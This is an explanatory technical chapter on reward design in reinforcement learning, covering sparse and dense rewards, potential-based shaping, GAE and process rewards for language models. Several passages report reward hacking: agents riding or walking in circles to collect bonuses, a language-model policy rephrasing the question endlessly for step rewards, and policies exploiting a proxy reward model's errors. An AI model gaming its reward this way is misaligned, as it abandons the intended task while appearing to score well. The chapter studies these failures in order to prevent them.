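Now suppose that each right choice earns 0.05 as soon as the learner makes it. The best policy is the same as before, and a perfect attempt still earns 1. But a single attempt now provides information about all 20 choices, and the gradient for each logit is 0.0125, about 26,000 times as large. The signal is stronger because the expected returns of the right and wrong options differ by 0.05, whereas averaging over luck only removes noise.

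RLVR has the same difficulty with hard prompts, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each of G answers is right with probability p, a group contains both with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, this is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 7.7 per cent at p = 0.01 and 0.8 per cent at p = 0.001. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to explain why models learn some objectives sooner than others.

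Zheng and colleagues trained language models to call software tools in a prescribed format, using 2,048 answers per step in groups of 4 to 32. The models learned the format in fewer steps when the groups were larger, which fits the formula. But larger groups do not make right answers more common. If one answer in 1,000 is right, about two groups per step contain a right answer, whether the groups have 4 members or 32. After division by the group's standard deviation, however, a lone right answer has an advantage of 1.5 in a group of 4 and 5.5 in a group of 32. When right answers are rare, larger groups therefore help mainly by giving more weight to the few that occur.

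### How distance from the target slows learning

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed REINFORCE on a task simple enough to solve mathematically. The policy draws its action, a single number, from a normal distribution, and the learner has to move the mean to a target. With the dense reward, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the action and the target. The sparse reward is a narrow bell curve around the target and almost zero elsewhere. The analysis averages over sampling noise, so it describes a learner with exact gradients.

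With the dense reward, the gap between the mean and the target shrinks by a constant proportion in each unit of time. The time needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial gap. With the sparse reward, let d be the initial gap divided by the effective width of the target, which depends on both the width of the bell curve and the amount of exploration. When d is well above 1, the time needed grows roughly as

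e^(d²/2) / d².

When the learner has to come within a tenth of a width of the target, starting 5 widths away instead of 3 increases the time it needs by 15 per cent with the dense reward and by a factor of about 700 with the sparse reward.

Vastola and colleagues also added a cost for large actions. With this cost, the sparse objective can have two peaks, one near the target and one near zero, where the learner makes no effort. A learner that starts far from the target may settle at zero, which they call quitting. The dense objective has only one peak, between zero and the target. Curricula, which begin with easier versions of the task, made little difference with dense rewards but were sometimes necessary with sparse ones.

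### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

The sparse reward slows learning because the objective is nearly flat far from the target. A reward model that scores every answer can cause the same problem if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The gradient is then small, because the spread of the rewards limits it. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small as the parameters move.

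Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, while the spread of those scores depends on the gaps between likely answers. A model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still give the likely ones almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can take arbitrarily long.

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly and still train a policy quickly. One such model gives a single good answer a much higher score than all the others, and may rank every pair of the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, it is right in at most 0.2 per cent of comparisons. The policy still learns to give the good answer in a time at most proportional to one over that answer's initial probability. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer. Accuracy matters more in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly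 accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

The spread of rewards also depends on the policy. If a reward model only separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, it gives the same reward to every proof from a policy that never writes a correct one. Razin and colleagues prove that, of two reward models, one can train some initial policies faster and others more slowly, even when all the policies start with the same expected true reward.

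In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and had it label pairs of answers for training five proxies. The proxies differed in how many of these pairs came from the policy; the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, even though it affects the gradient in the same way as a tenfold learning rate.

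| Reward used for training | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

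Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a proxy worked better than the true reward, which had a smaller spread than any of the five proxies. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors. A less accurate proxy can be the better choice for a short run if it gives the policy's likely answers more widely spread scores and still ranks them well enough.

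After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's spread, −0.51 with its accuracy on the dataset's answers, and 0.94 with the average of spread and accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which, the compressed reward, was built to have perfect accuracy and a small spread. Among the five trained proxies, spread also rises with accuracy on the policy's own answers, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. The compressed reward is better evidence that spread matters, because true reward rose slowly under it despite its perfect ranking.

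Razin and colleagues then tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the largest spread for every policy. It also produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

### Potential-based shaping

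A designer can add spread by paying bonuses for progress, but bonuses may change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never does. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from s to s′, on top of the task's own reward. The bonus is positive when the learner moves to a state with sufficiently higher potential, and it charges the learner for moving back.

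The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only those two remain. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The learner's actions cannot change its starting state, so shaping lowers the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) adds that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

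The theorem's conditions are easy to break in practice. The bonus must use the same discount factor as the task. If episodes can end in states with different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the learner's actions and acts as an extra bonus or penalty. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any bonus without this form makes the learner prefer a policy that is suboptimal in the original task for some choice of environment and reward function. This matters to a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. For example, the 0.05 for each right choice is not potential-based, because the learner keeps it at the end, yet it leaves the best policy in that task unchanged.

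A natural potential is a rough estimate of the return still to come. Klassen describes one from the original experiments, for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

### What shaping does to a policy gradient

The sum of bonuses from step t to the end of the episode is, by the same cancellation, −Φ(sₜ). Shaping therefore changes the expected return of an action to

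Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the reward spread in each state does not change. A REINFORCE update with full returns becomes (Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), where Gₜ is the original return from step t. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can change the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average.

In the task with 20 choices, let the potential be 0.05 times the number of right choices so far, and 0 once the attempt is over. Each right choice again earns 0.05 at once, but the learner loses all of these bonuses when the potential drops to 0 at the end. If the learner counts full returns, its gradient is as tiny as it was without any bonuses. The rewards after each choice contain no new information about which choices lead to success.

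The lower variance from shaping helps only if the learner lacks a good baseline. A learner that subtracts each state's average return, V(s), will subtract V(s) − Φ(s) once the rewards are shaped, and its updates will be exactly the same as before. In GRPO, shaping has no effect if each answer's advantage comes from its total shaped reward, because all the answers in a group start from the same prompt and subtracting the group mean removes Φ(s₀).

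Shaping can do more when the learner cuts its returns short. If it counts only the next k steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵏΦ(sₜ₊ₖ) − Φ(sₜ), and the first term depends on the learner's actions. In a corridor with a reward at the far end, 20 steps away, a learner that counts only the next five steps gets a return of zero until it is close to the end. If the potential is minus the distance to the end, walking forwards gives a higher return than walking back, even at the start.

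The potential then estimates the return beyond the five steps, and errors in that estimate cause bias. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance could lead this learner into a dead end near the goal and keep it there. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because it predicts the later return correctly.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO commonly replace part of the sampled return with a critic's predictions, so shaping can affect them too. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how, with a proof for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action and, after every move, corrects only the entry for the state and action just tried. The proof compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for each state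 s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections. Both learners' errors contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first because of the shaping reward and the second because its estimates for the next and current states start higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s).

The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if these probabilities depend only on the differences between a state's entries, as in most common methods. The same cancellation applies to an actor-critic method whose critic keeps a table of state values. Shaping is then equivalent to changing the critic's initial values, and its influence fades as the critic learns from real rewards.

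Shaping can slow learning if it gives the learner poor initial estimates. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the learner has to find a goal, the time needed to first reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. In a deterministic environment, estimates that start too high keep this growth polynomial, because each action tried turns out worse than estimated and the learner moves on to others. So although potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, it doesn't guarantee how quickly the learner will find it.

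### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Bonuses that are not potential-based can add spread even with full returns, but the learner may find ways to collect them without doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost nothing as it rode back.

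Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move from the last position to the goal has a reward of 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forwards along the row, going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step forwards and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the learner can repeat them indefinitely. Without discounting, each extra round trip increases the total reward, so the learner does best by never reaching the goal.

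Basing the bonus on a potential removes the loophole. If the four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has 0, a step forwards still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. The round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Whether the loophole does harm depends on other features of the task, such as the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the faulty bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106, so going back and forth is worth more than going straight to the goal.

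Language models that write reward functions make the same mistake. In an experiment from *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forwards. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time.

### Comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

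Wang and colleagues also compared PPO with and without hand-designed bonuses, which typically reward subgoals such as picking up the key. They used ten random seeds and 3,000 episodes per run. The table gives the success rate over the last 100 episodes for six of their grid tasks.

| Task | No bonuses | Hand-designed bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 100.0% |
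| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% |
| Blocked door, key and box | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The first two rows are the most informative because they show the same task at two grid sizes. On the small grid, the agent reached the goal by chance often enough to learn without bonuses. On the larger grid it rarely did, and it failed without bonuses but succeeded completely with them. In the four rooms, which have no key or other subgoal, the bonuses made the agent worse. The blocked door was too hard with or without them.

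An earlier method makes rewards dense without hand-designed bonuses. In 2023, Zhong, Wu and Si, in *A Long N-step Surrogate Stage Reward for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the reward at each step with a weighted average of the next N rewards:

r′ₖ = Σᵢ γⁱ rₖ₊ᵢ / Σᵢ γⁱ, with i running from 0 to N − 1.

The learner computes r′ only after collecting these rewards, so the signal is dense but still sampled. A single reward at the goal spreads back over the N steps that led to it. Averaging also reduces noise. If the rewards at different steps are independent and equally noisy, the variance of r′ at a discount factor of 0.99 is 20 per cent of the original for N = 5 and about 1 per cent for N = 100. Zhong and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the variance of the learned values falls by the same factor. Their proof also assumes that the surrogate rewards are independent, although with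 N = 100 the surrogates for neighbouring steps share 99 of their 100 rewards.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method with N = 100 on simulated control tasks. On a humanoid walking task, it raised the average scores of two actor-critic methods, DDPG from 1.3 to 250.9 and D4PG from 277.7 to 383.9. They added no noise to the rewards in these runs, so most of the gain probably came from passing information about later rewards back to earlier steps more quickly.

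Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate changes the objective, and one of their examples shows a possible danger. In a small maze with a reward of 1 at the end of a five-move path, the value ordinary Q-learning gave the best move rose steadily along the path, from 0.47 to 0.99. With the surrogate, the five values were 1.33, 1.45, 1.48, 1.36 and 0.99, so the learner valued being three moves from the goal more than being next to it. Every step shortly before the goal receives a share of the reward, and a longer route can collect more shares. The learner still found the shortest path in this maze, but the method does not guarantee this.

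Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, provide a cleaner comparison of dense and sparse rewards. They trained an agent to rotate a crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lined up with an X-ray beam, using only the pattern of spots that the crystal produced on a detector. With d₀ as the initial angle to the nearest target and dₜ as the angle after step t, the dense reward was

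100 (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t),

plus 100 for coming within five degrees of the target in at most 50 steps. The sparse version kept the final 100 but replaced the reward for progress with a penalty of 1 per step.

Without the factor √t, and ignoring discounting, the progress reward would be the change in the potential −100d/d₀. With the factor, it no longer has this form, and the agent can gain a small net reward by moving towards the target and then away again. But the progress rewards in an episode total at most 100, so the agent cannot collect unlimited reward by going in circles.

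The simulator computed the exact angle after every move, so neither version of the reward was affected by chance or a learned model's errors. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of earlier and more informative feedback, though Oppliger and colleagues made it for only one crystal type. The agent with sparse rewards learned more slowly but performed as well as the agent with dense rewards by the end of training.

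## Value functions as running estimates of the final outcome

Suppose a player makes three moves in a game and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An observer puts the player's chance of winning at 0.5 before the first move, 0.7 after it and 0.4 after the second. The third move wins the game, so the outcome is 1. If the player instead receives the change in the estimate after each move, the rewards are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. They add up to 0.5, the outcome minus the starting estimate, because the estimates in between cancel.

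This is potential-based shaping with the estimated chance of winning as the potential, so its effect depends on how many of the rewards the learner credits to each move. If it credits a move with every reward from that move onwards, the three moves get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which is the outcome minus the estimate before each move. All three are positive because the player won, so the update reinforces even the second move, which cut the estimated chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. If the learner credits each move only with the change immediately after it, the second move gets −0.3 and becomes less likely.

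### Temporal-difference errors

In reinforcement learning, the critic takes the place of the observer. Its value function V(s) estimates the return still to come from state s. The reward for a step plus the change in this estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If V is exact, the average of the TD error δₜ over everything that could follow action aₜ is the advantage, Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ). Multiplying δₜ by the score then gives an unbiased gradient estimate. δₜ averages over the randomness after the next state, but it still includes the randomness of the step itself, such as a roll of the dice or an opponent's reply.

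With an exact V and no discounting, the TD error at each step averages zero whatever happened before. The errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and in a game that is either won or lost, their variances add up to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 if the game starts at even odds. If 40 moves contribute equally, each TD error has a variance of 0.25/40 = 0.00625. Multiplying the first move's score by its TD error, instead of by the outcome minus the starting estimate, therefore reduces the variance of the multiplier by a factor of 40. Some of the remaining variance is signal, because it includes the differences between good and bad moves.

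Errors in the value function cause bias through the next state's value. An error in V(sₜ) is the same for every action, so it cancels in expectation, but an error in V(sₜ₊₁) depends on where the action leads. If the critic overrates attacking positions by 0.2, every move that leads to one gets 0.2 too much credit. When the game then returns to positions the critic rates correctly, the following TD error is 0.2 too low on average, but the update applies that correction to the next move instead of the move that led to the overrated position.

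### From one step to the whole episode

A learner can rely less on the critic by waiting longer before it uses an estimate. The k-step version of the advantage estimate is

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ),

which equals the discounted sum of the next k TD errors. The part before −V(sₜ) is called the k-step return, or n-step return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these estimates over all k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

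Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + …) = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is therefore a discounted sum of TD errors. In the three-move game, with no discounting, it gives the moves the following credit.

| Move | TD error | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.50 |
| Second | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
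| Third | +0.6 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

At λ = 1, the estimate is the actual return minus V(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, so it cannot bias the gradient, however inaccurate it is, but the estimate contains the noise of the whole episode. At λ = 0, the estimate is a single TD error, which usually has much lower variance but is biased unless the critic is exact.

To see what happens in between, let e(s) be the critic's error in state s. Substituting V + e for V in the formula changes the estimate by

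−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σₗ (γλ)ˡ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁).

The first term doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't bias the gradient. Without discounting, the weights on the critic's estimates for the next m states add up to 1 − λᵐ. With λ = 0.95, this is 40 per cent when 10 states remain and 99.4 per cent when 100 remain. The same λ can therefore give most of the weight to the outcome in a short episode and almost all of it to the critic in a long one. If every token of a language model's answer counts as a step, then with λ = 0.95 the final result has almost no direct effect on the updates for the early tokens of a long answer.

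Schulman and colleagues note that λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong, whereas γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, because their objective is the undiscounted return. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They used this method to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to walk, which took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time for the two-legged robots.

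They also warn against refitting the critic to a batch of episodes before using that batch to update the policy. In the extreme case, the critic fits the batch perfectly and every TD error is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the batch.

### GAE as reward shaping

Schulman and colleagues interpret GAE as reward shaping followed by a steeper discount. With V as the potential, the shaped reward at each step is the TD error. When the learner sums these rewards with the usual discount γ, the potential again acts only as a baseline. Summing them with the discount γλ instead gives GAE.

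The steeper discount makes sense because shaping moves the effects of an action forward in time. Schulman and colleagues define a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later:

χ(l; sₜ,aₜ) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ,aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ].

In a game with one reward at the end, an early move changes the expected reward only at the last step. After shaping with an exact V, the move changes the expected shaped reward only at the first step, because all later TD errors average zero whichever move the player made. Discounting the later rewards then removes only noise. With an approximate V, part of the move's effect remains in later steps. A discount of γλ cuts off most of the effect more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead, and this loss biases the gradient estimate.

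### The bounds of Kearns and Singh

The critic itself has to learn from experience, and it faces the same choice between long and short returns. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, derived the first rigorous bounds on its error. They consider a fixed policy and a table with one value per state. In each phase, the learner collects n new trajectories from every state and replaces each value with the average of the n k-step returns. Let Δₜ be the largest error in the table after phase t. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here a small probability of failure, not a TD error),

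Δₜ ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γᵏ Δₜ₋₁.

The first term comes from the noise in the k sampled rewards and grows with k. The second comes from the error in the old value estimates at the end of each k-step return and shrinks with k. The proof bounds how far the average reward at each of the k steps can differ from its expectation, and adds the largest possible error in the old values, discounted by γᵏ.

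If the bound holds in every phase and the initial error is 1, repeating it gives

Δₜ ≤ (1 − γᵏᵗ)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γᵏᵗ.

Larger values of k reduce the error faster but leave a larger error in the end. With γ = 0.9, n = 3,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound after one phase is 0.95 for one-step returns and 0.76 for 25-step returns. It eventually approaches 0.48 for one-step returns and 0.74 for 25-step returns, and the one-step bound falls below the 25-step bound in the seventh phase. Kearns and Singh conclude that the learner should start with long returns and shorten them as its estimates improve.

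For returns averaged with λ, the bound is

Δₜ ≤ minₖ { (1 − (γλ)ᵏ)/(1 − γλ) × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + (γλ)ᵏ/(1 − γλ) } + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) × Δₜ₋₁.

The factor in front of the old error is the total weight that GAE puts on the critic's future errors in an endless episode. It falls as λ rises. Kearns and Singh tested the predictions for k on a ring of five states, averaging over 5,000 runs. Larger values of k again led to faster learning but a worse final error, and decreasing k over time worked better than any fixed value they tried.

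These are upper bounds on the error. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates*, note that the variance term omits the randomness in which states the trajectories reach and the noise already in the old estimates. The bound also grows without limit as k increases, because of the factor log k, even though the return is bounded.

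They analysed the variance directly in the same setting, and proved that after many phases the variance of a k-step estimate is at most that of averaging n complete returns, for any k. The variance can be lower because each state's value already averages over earlier trajectories, so when n trajectories end in different states, the new estimate indirectly uses many more than n. If all n end in the same state, they share one old estimate and its error, and the benefit can disappear. The result concerns noise in the critic's table, so it doesn't guarantee a good policy gradient from a neural network.

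### A game with a lot of luck

Yahtzee, a dice game with 13 turns and three decisions per turn, is a useful test because dynamic programming gives the best possible average score, 254.6. In *Yahtzee* (2026), Pape trained one agent by REINFORCE with full returns and a learned baseline, and another by one-step actor-critic, which uses the TD error. The actor-critic agent averaged 230.4 points after 250,000 games and 241.8 after a million, while the REINFORCE agent averaged 189.8 and 203.7.

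Pape trained an agent to maximise only the score of a single turn, and it did about as well as REINFORCE, averaging 201.5 over full games after training on the equivalent of half a million games. Ignoring later turns biases the gradient, but it also removes the noise from up to 12 turns of dice rolls.

The actor-critic agent still had trouble with distant consequences. A player earns 35 extra points for reaching a total of 63 in six of the categories, which takes planning over many turns. The agent earned this bonus in 25 per cent of games, against 68 per cent under perfect play. Larger values of λ brought no significant improvement, and values of 0.8 or more made the agent clearly worse. Pape had expected larger values to help, because they carry later rewards back to earlier decisions more directly. Most configurations had only one random seed, and REINFORCE was harder to tune, so the exact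 gaps are uncertain. Even so, a 38-point lead is large when the best agent is only 13 points short of perfect play.

### Process rewards from continuations

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and V is the probability that the model will reach a right answer. Adding a token to a state can lead to only one next state, so an exact V would give the exact advantage of every token.

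A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Early versions learned from steps that people had marked as right or wrong, but this marking is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with continuations. A language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from the end of a step. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, which estimates V under the completer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the answer and 0 otherwise.

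Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step for about 440,000 solutions, and trained the reward model on hard labels because these fitted easily into ordinary language-model training. A hard label estimates the probability that at least one of the eight continuations succeeds, rather than the success rate. If a single continuation succeeds with probability q, that probability is 1 − (1 − q)⁸, so a mistake that cuts q from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it only from 0.996 to 0.94. They also compared both kinds of label with human judgements of 160 steps. Hard labels matched the human judgements 86 per cent of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept improving. The choice of label made little difference to how well the reward model picked out correct solutions.

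They then trained two models with PPO, using either a learned score at the end of each solution or a score after every step. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model and test | Before PPO | Score at the end | Score after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
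| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. As with DeepSeekMath's process supervision, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of averaging over random outcomes, because it may come from the timing of the rewards or from the extra information in the continuations. The model that scored only the end of a solution did not have that information.

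The step scores also became outdated. Before PPO, picking the best of 256 Mistral solutions by step scores solved 37.3 per cent of a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After PPO, picking by step scores solved 41.1 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

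Researchers disagree about the quality of automatic labels. Wang and colleagues found that theirs produced a better reward model than a public set of human labels, but they had four times as much data, and the human labels were for another model's solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites comparisons in which automatic labels were worse than human annotations or a language model's judgements. The labels also measure different things, since a wrong step from which the model usually recovers should get a high success rate but a low mark for correctness. Correctness is the better label for finding mistakes, but a policy gradient needs the success rate. The survey also describes PRIME, a method that avoids separate labelling by deriving step rewards from outcome labels alone. PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new answers,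 which helps to keep the scores current.

### Paying for progress

Using the success rate as the reward for each step changes the objective. A solution with ten steps, each scored 0.9, would receive a total reward of 9, while an equally good solution with three steps would receive 2.7. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found an extreme case. When they rewarded a policy after each step with the success rate of a much stronger model, the policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it. The stronger model could still solve the problem after every rephrasing, so each one received a high reward.

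They recommend rewarding the change in the success rate instead, as in the three-move game. A step that only rephrases then gets a reward of about zero. But if the success rate is that of the policy being trained, the change is that policy's own advantage, which the policy gradient already uses. Adding α times this advantage to each step's reward multiplies the average update by 1 + α without changing its direction. A good estimate of the advantage could still reduce noise.

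Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call the prover. The total credit for a step becomes

Q^π(s,a) + α A^μ(s,a),

where π is the policy in training and A^μ is the step's advantage under the prover μ. Over a whole solution, the prover's advantages add up to the outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. Crediting each step with all the later advantages would thus remove most of their effect, as with any potential. They have an effect because each step gets credit only for its own change.

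The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because one that always fails or always succeeds gives every step an advantage of zero. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and keep the best attempt, which raises a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If two possible steps lead to success rates of 0.2 and 0.4, their values differ by 0.2 under the policy itself, by 0.28 under best-of-4 and by 0.0008 under best-of-32. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement that grows with the spread of the prover's advantages and falls if the prover and the policy disagree too much about which steps are good. Such disagreement causes bias, since a step that helps the prover may be useless to a policy that cannot finish the solution.

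The experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on MATH. Adding learned progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 11 per cent for the smaller model and 15 per cent for the larger, over 7 per cent more than the outcome reward alone. Training also needed about a sixth as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both models was the smaller model before reinforcement learning. The policy in training overtook this prover within a few updates.

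Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration. The outcome reward penalises every step of a failed solution, while the progress reward still reinforces any useful steps in it. Their results therefore support denser rewards with a larger spread, but don't measure how much noise the rewards removed.

### VinePPO: fresh continuations instead of a critic

A learned critic can have good overall accuracy and still be nearly useless for comparing steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined the critics that PPO trains alongside a language model and found that, by the standard measure, they explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper also estimated the true value of each reasoning step from 256 continuations. Given five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one barely more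 often than chance for most of training. It was also less accurate late in a solution than early on, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data.

A critic can explain much of the variance in returns but still rank the steps within a solution poorly, because much of that variance can come from differences between easy and hard problems. Only errors that differ between actions bias a policy gradient, and explained variance mostly doesn't measure those. Near-ties may cause some of the ranking errors, because most steps barely change the chance of success. But they can't explain all of them, since averages of only nine continuations picked the best step far more reliably than the critic did.

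VinePPO uses these averages in place of the critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy samples K = 9 continuations, and the fraction that are correct is the estimate of V. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives this advantage. The gradient estimate is unbiased for any K, because the continuations come from the current policy and the real checker scores them.

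Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's other settings unchanged, so the comparison isolates the source of the value estimates. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with a larger lead on MATH. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy further. All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, but this count excludes VinePPO's extra continuations, so training time is a fairer measure. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and about a third for the smaller.

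### Why GRPO has no critic and DeepSeek-R1 no process rewards

GRPO's developers dropped the critic largely to save memory and computation. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' set-up, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model took up 112 gigabytes, including its optimiser's data, which doubled the memory needed for training. GRPO's developers also doubted that a critic could learn accurate values for every token when the only reward comes after the last one. The critic's poor rankings in the VinePPO experiments support this doubt. They also help explain why methods that give all tokens the same credit compete so well with PPO, since little is lost by dropping a critic that can hardly tell good steps from bad.

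DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with GRPO and outcome rewards. Its developers also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, general reasoning has no clear division into steps. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, which then needs retraining and complicates the process. The developers considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

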